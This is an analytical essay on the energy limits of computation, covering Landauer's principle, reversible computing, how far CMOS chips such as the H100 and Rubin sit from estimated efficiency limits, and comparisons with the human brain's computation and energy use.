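Early tests did not always erase the bit completely. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, solved this problem by using electric forces to control a particle 200 nanometers across. A computer adjusted the forces to the particle's position every 10 milliseconds, so that they acted like two valleys with a hill between them. To erase the bit, the computer lowered the hill, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the hill again and removed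 the tilt, so the particle always ended up on the right.

For very slow erasures, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, and the prediction is kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. Without the tilt, the particle ended up on either side at random, so the procedure erased nothing, and the work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Single erasures sometimes took less work than the limit because random collisions pushed the particle the right way, but the average did not.

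Faster erasures took more work:

work / kT = 0.71 + 1.39/t,

where t is the duration in units of about 15 seconds. An erasure lasting 15 seconds therefore took 2.1 kT, three times the limit. Smaller memories can be much faster, but they also pay for speed. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) shows that when erasure is fast, demanding more speed or reliability raises the heat much more steeply than it does near the slow limit.

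In an experiment described in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), erasing a bit stored in a trap with two unequal valleys can take less than kT × ln 2. A particle that ends up in the wider valley has more possible positions than before, which partly offsets the reduction from two possible valleys to one. But writing new random bits moves the particle back into the narrower valley half the time, and on average this takes as much energy as the erasure saved, so the limit still holds over the full cycle.

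### From erased bits to operations

John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release kT × ln 2 of heat. According to Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, this was wrong, and Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must release heat. In the general form given in *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022), the minimum heat depends on how much the operation changes the entropy of the data. Swapping two bits loses no information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If its inputs are random, they carry 2 bits of information and its output carries 0.81, so a gate that discards its inputs loses 1.19 bits.

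Forethought uses this kind of count to convert the Landauer limit into FLOPs. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per joule.

A real multiplier erases far more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, describe a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, which multiply each bit of one number by each bit of the other, and 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which sum the results. A full adder takes five gates and a half adder two, which makes 64 gates in total. The same layout for 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, or 320 gates. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks* lists 344 and 384 gates for two common 8-bit designs. (It also lists a design with only 33, which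 is implausible for a circuit of this kind.)

If every gate erases one bit when it overwrites its previous output, an 8-bit multiplication erases at least 320 bits and an 8-bit addition erases about 40. Neural networks do about as many additions as multiplications, so the average is about 180 erasures per FLOP, or 18 times Forethought's count. This lowers the limit to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per joule. The estimate is rough because floating-point numbers need smaller multipliers but extra circuits for their exponents.

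Neither count is a proven minimum. Forethought assumes that each operation discards both of its inputs, and the gate count assumes that each gate discards its previous output. Frank (2019) points out in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* that a whole circuit could in principle change from its old state to its new one in a single slow step, without a loss for every gate.

The minimum could be much lower. For example, multiplying a vector of 4,096 numbers by a square matrix takes about 34 million FLOPs, but if the matrix stays in memory, the computer only has to erase the 4,096 input numbers. At 8 bits each, that is 32,768 bits, or about one bit for every thousand FLOPs. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for the information that a whole computation loses, so it sets no fixed minimum per FLOP. The figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ is an engineering estimate for machines that discard data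 at every operation.

### Limits from quantum mechanics and gravity

Physics also limits how fast matter can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least

time = πħ / (2E)

to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first, where ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Hans Bremermann had proposed similar limits earlier, but Lloyd notes that critics faulted them for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The energy in this formula only has to be present in the system, which need not release it as heat.

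Lloyd applies the formula to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. If all of its mass were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second and store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. It would be a plasma at almost 600 million kelvin, and correcting its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off. If gravity compressed the computer into a black hole, its maximum speed would stay the same, but its memory would shrink to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives speed limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel work and a billion times lower for serial work.

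For ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates 10⁴⁰ operations per second. An H100 processor performs about 10¹⁵, and at that speed heat is a much tighter limit. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, flipping a bit in a nanosecond requires only 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, about 17,000 times less than the Landauer limit for erasing it. The quantum requirement exceeds the Landauer limit only if the bit flips in less than 0.06 trillionths of a second.

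### Computing without erasing

A computer can clear a bit without releasing heat if it still has the data it used to compute that bit. Running the computation backward returns the bit to its known starting value. Frank explains that heat is unavoidable only when a bit that depends on other data escapes into the surroundings, because their random motion destroys the bit's connection to that data.

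An AND gate cannot run backward, since an output of 0 can come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping its inputs. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again returns it to 0. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps like this can carry out any computation. The computer keeps all intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backward until the intermediate results are gone.

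This at least doubles the number of steps and can take a lot of memory. Generating one token with the 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 billion FLOPs. If each FLOP leaves 8 surplus bits, the computer has to hold 16 GB of them until it runs the computation backward, which is four times the size of the model's parameters at 4 bits each.

Recomputing some results saves memory. The computer can calculate the first half of a task, use the result to calculate the second half, and then undo the first half, for a total of three half-length runs. It can keep splitting each half in the same way. A task with 1,024 stages then takes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, runs of a stage, but the computer keeps at most 11 intermediate states at a time instead of 1,024. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) cites research on the tradeoff between time, memory and erasures. A computer that erases some of its intermediate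 results needs less time and memory.

Reversible circuits also have to change state gradually. In Jun and colleagues' experiment, the work above the minimum was inversely proportional to the duration. If a circuit follows the same rule, cutting its heat tenfold makes it ten times slower, so it takes ten times as many circuits to keep the same total speed.

Errors force even a reversible computer to release some heat. An error introduces randomness into the data, and removing it releases at least kT × ln 2 for each bit of randomness removed. If one operation in a million goes wrong, the average heat per operation is at least a millionth of the Landauer limit. Reversible computing could therefore go far below Forethought's estimate, but only with very reliable parts and much more hardware or time.

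### Does learning have its own minimum?

Training stores information in a model's parameters, so there could also be a minimum energy for each bit learned. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, proved such a limit for a model of a single neuron. The neuron has to learn a random yes-or-no label for each of a set of inputs. Thermal noise constantly moves its weights, and a learning force pushes them toward values that reproduce the labels. The information learned is how much the neuron's answers reduce uncertainty about the correct labels, which is at most one bit per label. It satisfies

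bits learned ≤ (entropy gained by the weights + heat released / T) / (k × ln 2).

The entropy term allows learning with almost no heat. Suppose that a neuron has one weight and learns one label. If the learning force is strong but increases very slowly, the neuron learns almost the full bit, and the entropy of the weight increases by about one bit. The weight starts near zero and ends up clearly positive or negative, depending on the label, so its value becomes more uncertain to someone who does not know the label. Resetting the weight so that it can learn another label releases the heat that learning did not.

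Takahashi and Hayashi use the inequality to derive a limit for learning systems in general. A model cannot learn more about the process that produced its data than it learns about the data, so the same limit applies to both. If the system reuses its memory and the memory's entropy is the same after each round, the entropy term is zero, and the system can learn at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

Without this condition, the energy per bit has no minimum. In Takahashi and Hayashi's example, a system receives blank memory from outside and flips each blank bit if the matching bit of data is 1. This step is reversible, so given enough time, the system can copy all the data while releasing arbitrarily little heat. The limit holds again once the calculation includes the heat released when the memory was blanked beforehand.

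The 2016 proof covers learning without feedback in a single-layer network. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) extended the proof to learning a general rule from a teacher's examples, and *Theoretical bound of the efficiency of learning* (2022) derives a stricter bound. Takahashi and Hayashi assume that the inequality also holds for the learner they study. This assumption matters little for a model's parameters, because any computer that overwrites data in its memory has to erase the old data, whatever the learning method.

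Real training is far from the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two open models from the Pythia series, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion, trained on the same text. They estimate that training the larger model took 4.4 billion more joules. The larger model needs about 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token of a test text, which saves 450 million bits over a billion tokens, or 0.1 bits per joule. Over a trillion tokens the result would be 100 bits per joule, so the figure depends on an arbitrary choice of test length. Both figures are more than 18 orders of magnitude below the limit.

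### A minimum for intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, extends the Landauer limit from bits to performance. Perrier assumes that I, a system's weighted score on the chosen tasks, is at most α × N, where N is the number of irreversible operations and α is a constant, and concludes that

energy ≥ k × T × ln 2 × I/α.

Actual hardware uses many times this minimum, and the minimum itself depends on the value assumed for α. If a program scores 1 with a trillion irreversible operations, α is 10⁻¹² and the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules. If another program gets the same score with a billion, the minimum is a thousand times lower. Perrier argues that planning requires irreversible steps because it merges possible histories and overwrites memory. But Bennett's result implies that a computer can do the same planning reversibly, so a high score does not by itself require many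 erasures. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the link between intelligence and irreversible computation holds. Without an independent limit on α, the formula does not give a minimum energy for any particular ability.

### The energy to store what a model knows

At the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters holds 3.6 trillion bits. Writing them into reused memory at the Landauer limit releases

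3.6 × 10¹² × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻⁸ joules.

Suppose training this model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion FP16 operations per second at about 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule. At that efficiency, the training run uses about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or almost 100 gigawatt-hours. This is more than 10²² times the minimum energy needed to store the result.

Training also overwrites the parameters many times, but the minimum heat released by rewriting all 16 bits of every parameter a million times is only 0.05 joules. If the computer discards data at every operation, the minimum for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs of arithmetic is much higher, about 5 kilowatt-hours by Forethought's count and about 70 by the gate count. The minimum energy for storing knowledge does not constrain AI models in practice, because almost all the energy goes into the operations that find the right parameters.

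## How far silicon chips are from their limits

Nvidia's H100 processor uses about 700,000 times as much energy for an 8-bit operation as the Landauer limit requires of a machine that erases a bit at every gate. Ordinary chips can close only part of that gap. Almost all of them use CMOS, which represents each bit by electric charge on transistors and the wires between them. When the bit changes, the charge drains away and its energy turns into heat. Ho and colleagues, whose multiplier circuit supplied the gate count above, estimated in 2023 the minimum energy a CMOS chip could use per operation if engineers designed it mainly to save energy.

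### Switching transistors and charging wires

Their model adds the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V².

N is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, and Q is the heat each one releases. Each switch also charges a wire of average length L to the supply voltage V. C is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, or the charge each unit of length holds per volt. Charging and then draining the wire releases C × L × V² of heat.

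Q has to be well above the Landauer limit, because thermal noise would often flip a bit held with energy close to that limit. With a margin for reliability, Ho and colleagues put Q at 10 to 350 times the limit.

To estimate N, they count the transistors in a 4-bit multiplier. Its AND gates, full adders and half adders use 368, which a compact design might reduce to about 300. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any clock cycle, so the minimum for N is about 30. Real chips need far more transistors because they also have to control the arithmetic and move its results. An H100 has 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it performs per cycle. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that is still ten times the roughly 4,800 that a 16-bit multiplier needs. The range for N therefore runs up to 3,000.

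| Input | Present chips | Most optimistic | Least optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation (N) | about 900 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Heat per transistor switch (Q), in joules | | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Wire capacitance (C), in picofarads per cm | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Wire length per switch (L), in nanometers | 240 | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The figure of 900 is a tenth of the H100's 148,000 transistors, divided by 16 to convert from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. The wire lengths are based on each switch charging a wire about five times as long as the spacing between transistor gates, as in the H100. The least optimistic value uses the spacing projected for 2037 in the industry's roadmap, and the most optimistic uses 2.5 nanometers, about a twentieth of today's spacing.

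A third kind of loss is leakage, the small current that transistors let through even when they are off. In an older flat design, 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts, most of an H100's 700 watts. FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, can reduce this to about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out.

Ho and colleagues then drew random values from the ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. A simple multiplier needs about 16 times as many gates for 16-bit numbers as for 4-bit ones, so the typical result is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Ho and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold for this improvement.

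The most optimistic values cannot all hold at once. A 12.5-nanometer wire at the lowest capacitance and voltage would carry only 0.16 of an electron's charge. Low voltage also makes leakage significant. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor's gate voltage must fall by at least 0.06 volts to cut its current tenfold, so at a supply of 0.1 volts the "on" current can be at most about 46 times the "off" current. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is negligible only if voltages stay high enough.

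### Why other estimates are lower

In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, a 2023 talk from Sandia National Laboratories, Frank and Edwards estimate that the energy efficiency of conventional CMOS is only about ten times from its limit. The industry's roadmap projects a twofold gain in the energy efficiency of logic between 2022 and 2037, and they expect thermal noise to cause trouble after another factor of about four. To make the "on" current r times the "off" current, a transistor needs an energy of at least kT × ln r for each electron in its channel. The wires and other loads attached to a logic gate multiply this energy by 30 to 40.

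Frank and Edwards's figures would allow a gain of about twelvefold if engineers could lower the voltage to 0.245 volts. That is also the middle of Ho and colleagues' range on a logarithmic scale, so voltage doesn't explain the disagreement. Most of it comes from the wires. In the middle of their ranges, capacitance per centimeter is a third of today's value and wires are a fifth as long, which together reduce the energy 16-fold. The roadmap contains no reduction in capacitance and only slightly shorter wires.

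With every input in the middle of its range, the formula gives a 410-fold improvement over the H100. The random draws give half that, because the larger of the two losses makes up most of the sum. If capacitance stays at today's level and wires shorten only as much as the roadmap expects, the improvement is 60-fold. If the voltage also stops falling at the roadmap's 0.6 volts, it is 11-fold.

The two estimates also differ in scope, since Frank and Edwards measure a logic gate and Ho and colleagues measure a whole processor. A processor can also improve by using fewer transistors for each operation. Between 1997 and 2022, the efficiency of the world's fastest supercomputer rose about 41,600-fold, and Frank and Edwards attribute a factor of 200 to better transistors and a factor of 208 to better system design.

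Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the energy efficiency of brains and chips, uses a much larger reliability margin. He estimates that a fast, dependable switch needs at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules or so, twice the top of Ho and colleagues' range. Transistors of the H100's generation use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so switching energy could fall only 2.5-fold. His limit for low-precision arithmetic is about 10¹⁵ operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation counts as sixteen 4-bit ones, the H100 performs 2.3 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, and the limit is 44 times higher. That factor matches the "one to two orders of magnitude" associated with his analysis and lies in the lower part of Ho and colleagues' spread.

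Ho and colleagues' estimate is reasonable for what chips might do with much better wires, but nobody has shown how to build those wires. Wire capacitance per centimeter did not improve meaningfully between 2007 and 2022. With today's wire materials, a limit of 10 to 60 times the H100's efficiency is easier to defend than their 200 times.

### What new chips have gained

The H100 dates from 2022, and Nvidia has since released two more generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Their peak speeds are hard to compare because makers quote them on different terms. Nvidia's headline figure for a Rubin chip is 50 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second, but Nvidia marks it as a sparse figure, which counts operations that the chip can skip because some of the numbers are zero. The dense figure, which counts only operations the chip performs, is 35 × 10¹⁵. Frank and Edwards's baseline also uses a sparse figure, the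 H100's 8-bit speed. They give 253 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per operation, but 700 watts at that speed works out at 177, and at the dense speed it works out at 354.

The power of a single Rubin chip is less certain. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a secondary source, gives 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts depending on the operating mode. On that basis, the dense peak figures in trillions of operations per joule are:

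| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.4 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| FP8 | 2.8 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| FP4 | no FP4 circuits | 15 to 19 | |

Moving from FP16 on an H100 to FP4 on a Rubin chip raises efficiency by a factor of 11 to 14. Lower precision accounts for a factor of 8.75, the ratio of Rubin's FP4 speed to its FP16 speed. The remaining factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 is the improvement at FP16. This understates Nvidia's progress, because its engineers devoted the new circuits mainly to low precision, and the improvement at FP8 is larger.

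Gains from lowering numerical precision will run out soon. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching 1 bit. Below 4 bits, a model also tends to need more parameters to stay as accurate, which cancels part of the saving.

The estimated distance from the limit also depends on how operations at different precisions are converted. In its figures on chip prices, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation is worth four 4-bit ones. Ho and colleagues' conversion makes it worth sixteen. Rubin's ratio of 8.75 falls between the two because a real chip also spends energy moving numbers, and that energy grows only in proportion to their length. As a result, Rubin is 130 to 170 times below Ho and colleagues' limit at FP16 and 240 to 310 times below it at FP4. Four years of new chips have closed little of the estimated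 gap.

Whole data centers do slightly worse than single chips. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin chips, or one for every 2,500 watts, which gives 1.6 trillion FP16 operations per joule. That may be optimistic, because Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the processors' share of the power in AI data centers at about 40%. At that share, each chip would get only 1,000 watts and would have to reach its maximum speed while running well below its maximum power.

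### Moving the data

None of these figures includes the full cost of getting numbers to the arithmetic circuits. Ho and colleagues collect typical energies for present chips:

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| One FP16 operation, arithmetic only | about 150 fJ |
| Moving one bit across the chip | 600 fJ |
| Reading one bit from the main memory | about 5,000 fJ |

Reading a 16-bit parameter from memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times the energy of one operation with it. Each parameter is used in two operations per token, so reading it again for every token adds 40,000 femtojoules per operation. The whole H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation at its peak. To bring the memory energy per operation down to that level, the chip has to use each parameter for about 57 tokens every time it reads it. It does this by processing many queries at once, which explains much of the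 twelvefold saving from batching in *Intelligence per Watt*.

Smaller transistors don't reduce the energy lost in long wires. By the model's formula, a one-centimeter wire with today's capacitance loses about 10⁻¹² joules per bit at 0.7 volts, so moving a 4-bit number that far takes about 4 × 10⁻¹² joules. At Ho and colleagues' limit, a 4-bit operation would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and the chip would have to reuse the number some 18,000 times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the move. Their estimate assumes wires the length of those inside an arithmetic unit, so the 200-fold room for improvement is an upper estimate for any workload that relies on distant memory.

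Memory also limits speed. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the parameters takes 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.2% of the time. Serving many users at once spreads the reading over more tokens. An H100 at FP16 needs about 295 simultaneous queries to keep its circuits fully busy, if each query produces one token per reading of the parameters. A Rubin chip at FP4 needs about 456, because its arithmetic has sped up more than its memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second when Nvidia presented the chip, but Nvidia now specifies 19.2.

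This imbalance has been growing for years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, computing speed doubles about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1. The newest chips have partly reversed the trend for some kinds of work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates how many requests with a long stored context all the AI chips sold so far could serve. That capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster links between chips can thus add useful capacity that peak speed doesn't measure.

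Even this measure overstates what users get. The Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) says that when Epoch AI checked its estimate with the open model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. It also says Epoch AI estimates that capacity per chip will rise about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Rubin, after an eightfold rise from the H200 to the GB300.

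### How long the room could last

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) is the usual source for the pace of improvement. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every two years, and a 207-fold gain takes

ln 207 / ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years.

Ho and colleagues cite a slower rate for graphics processors at 32-bit precision, a doubling every 2.7 years over about 15 years.

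| Room above the H100 | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (Frank and Edwards) | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50-fold | 12 years | 15 years |
| 207-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 16 years | 21 years |
| 1,000-fold | 21 years | 27 years |

If efficiency improves at the faster rate of 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, the 207-fold gain would be complete in 2038. At that rate, Rubin would be 3.8 times as efficient as the H100, but its FP16 efficiency is lower than that. Starting from Rubin's FP16 efficiency instead moves the date to about 2041.

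Both calculations assume that progress won't slow before it reaches the limit, but it probably will. The roadmap's twofold gain in 15 years is about 5% a year, so the rest would have to come from better chip design and lower precision. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses a model fitted to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 to forecast speed. It predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035 as transistors stop shrinking, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations per second outside the specialized matrix circuits. Rubin, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴, has already reached the lower end of that range, although the forecast leaves out stacked chips, which could go further.

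The two limits interact through heat. Frank and Edwards calculate that the roadmap allows speed per square centimeter to rise at most about 14.6-fold by 2037, and that this would raise heat per square centimeter about eightfold. To keep the heat at today's level, makers would have to slow a 3.18-gigahertz circuit to about 440 megahertz. The price of electricity is a weaker incentive than heat to improve efficiency. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

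### Hardware outside the model

Ho and colleagues' limit applies to digital chips that discard the energy of each bit and keep memory separate from logic. Hardware that lacks one of these features could exceed it.

Reversible circuits recover the energy instead of discarding it. If a circuit raises the voltage on a wire gradually over a time t, through a resistance R, a steady current of C × V/t flows (C here is the capacitance of the whole wire), and the heat is

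current² × R × t = C × V² × (R × C/t).

Doubling the switching time t halves the heat, until leakage becomes the main loss. Frank and Edwards simulated simple reversible memory chains and found losses of a few attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules) per transistor, even with decades-old manufacturing processes. They calculate that reversible CMOS could be about 400 times as efficient as conventional CMOS at the same voltage. That figure is for a chip drawing only 0.01 watts, where the circuits can switch slowly, and matching the 700 watts of an H100 would take 70,000 such chips. It also leaves out gate leakage and the extra circuitry that reversible designs need. The power supply has to recover the energy, and the Sandia team's resonator for this has worked only in simulations with a simple load. Sandia sent a reversible test chip for manufacture in August 2020, but the efficiency gains above come from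 calculations and simulations, and a working AI processor would have to solve all of these problems at once.

Analog chips are designed to use less energy moving data. They store each parameter as the conductance of a small device in a grid. When voltages are applied to the rows, each device produces a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The grid therefore multiplies a vector by a matrix without reading the parameters from memory. Noise limits the precision, and converting between analog and digital signals takes energy. In 2023, IBM researchers presented a chip with 35 million such devices that ran speech-recognition networks at up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That is close to Rubin's peak of 15 to 19 trillion at FP4, even though IBM's chip was made with an older manufacturing process, but the largest network had only about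 45 million parameters.

Thermodynamic chips use random thermal motion to do part of the computation, such as drawing random samples, which takes a digital chip many separate operations. Normal Computing built an early prototype from eight coupled electrical circuits on a circuit board and used it to sample from bell-shaped distributions and invert small matrices. This prototype is too small to show whether the approach would save energy on a network with billions of parameters, where connecting the circuits would again require long wires.

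## The brain as a comparison

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of what an H100 draws at full load, so anything people can do with their minds is possible at that power. The brain already exists, whereas estimates of the limits of chips depend on transistors and wires that nobody has built. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the brain accounts for roughly 2% of body weight and 20% of the body's energy use, or closer to half in infants. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses a figure of 12 watts and warns that FLOPs per second may be the wrong measure of a nervous system's speed.

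### How many operations match a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, estimated how many FLOPs per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. His main method counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses (junctions with other neurons), or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total.

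A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its outgoing synapses. Most neurons fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second, and the brain's energy supply narrows this range. According to a 2003 calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives

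(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spike per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second.

In the simplest model, an arriving spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, set by the strength of the synapse. A computer can reproduce this with one addition, or one FLOP. Real synapses are more complicated, and they change as the brain learns. Carlsmith finds a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second plausible, and the upper end allows about 100 FLOPs per spike. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

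He also thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹. That estimate rests partly on the Landauer limit, which allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second on 20 watts at body temperature.

Much higher estimates exist for simulating a brain, which is a different task from matching what it does. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulation takes between 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for a coarse model and 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Matching what a brain does needs far less detail, just as a program can add numbers without simulating the transistors of a calculator. How much less is uncertain. Researchers have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

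### Operations and energy

If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOPs per joule. Nvidia's Rubin chip reaches about a third of that at its FP4 peak. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the brain would be 30 to 40 times less efficient than Rubin. At the high end, it would be about 300 times more efficient, close to the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS. The comparison is inexact because the brain's 20 watts also cover memory, long-distance signalling and keeping cells alive, while the chip's peak figure leaves out most of the energy used to move data.

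A person multiplying two long numbers on paper performs far less than one FLOP per second, as a commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out. The 10¹⁵ figure describes what a computer might need to imitate the brain, and the brain can't use those operations for other tasks.

Comparing energy per finished task avoids this conversion. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used as much energy per query as a brain uses in 27 seconds when the processor handled 64 queries together, and in more than five minutes when it handled one at a time. Small models may therefore already use less energy than people on questions that take a person several minutes, if they can answer them.

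### A lifetime of learning

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, a brain's computation over that time is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOPs,

and Carlsmith's range stretches this from 10²² to 10²⁶. Some estimates of how far AI software could still improve start from this figure. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train Grok 4, released that July, which made it the largest published estimate for any model at the time. That is 500 times the central figure for a human lifetime, with a range from 5 to 50,000 times.

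A brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, which is about 180 times as much. But a developer trains a model once and can then copy it, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

The gap is wider for language. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words, or 200 million tokens, in 20 years. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many.

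People also learn from their senses, which deliver far more data than words do. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on how close the brain is to physical limits, Cannell estimates that a lifetime of sensory input, compressed almost without loss, would about fill the brain's storage. He puts that storage at roughly 5 bits per synapse, or around 10¹⁵ bits in total, which is nearly 20 times the size of Llama 3's training text after similar compression. Most of the sensory input is probably unnecessary for language and reasoning, because people born blind acquire both.

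### Synapses and the genome

The estimate of information per synapse comes from a 2015 study in which Bartol and colleagues used electron microscopy to examine tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Larger synapses transmit stronger signals, so size indicates strength. In some places, one nerve fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both had received the same signals and were almost identical in size, so the small remaining differences show how precisely the tissue sets a synapse's strength. From this, Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse can have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

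At 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses come to 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 60 to 600 terabytes. The largest model in Li's fact tests has 1.6 trillion parameters. At the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, it would hold 1/80 to 1/800 as much as a brain. However, 4.7 bits is what it takes to record a synapse's strength, which makes it more like a parameter's precision than the information a parameter turns out to hold. If the model is also counted by precision, at 16 bits per parameter, the brain's total is 18 to 180 times the model's.

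The genome is much smaller than either. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. That is less than one bit for every 70,000 bits of synaptic strength. The genome can't specify each synapse's strength, so it can only encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience.

One objection to the lifetime estimate of 10²⁴ FLOPs is that it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution shaped the brain's starting point, a search that may have been enormous. But the result fits in the genome's 775 megabytes, apart from the cellular machinery that reads it, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. A good learning method can therefore be short, even if it is hard to find.

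| | Human brain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per joule | 5 × 10¹³ (5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵) | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ (Rubin, FP4 peak) |
| Computation for learning, in FLOPs | 10²⁴ (10²² to 10²⁶) | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, 2025) |
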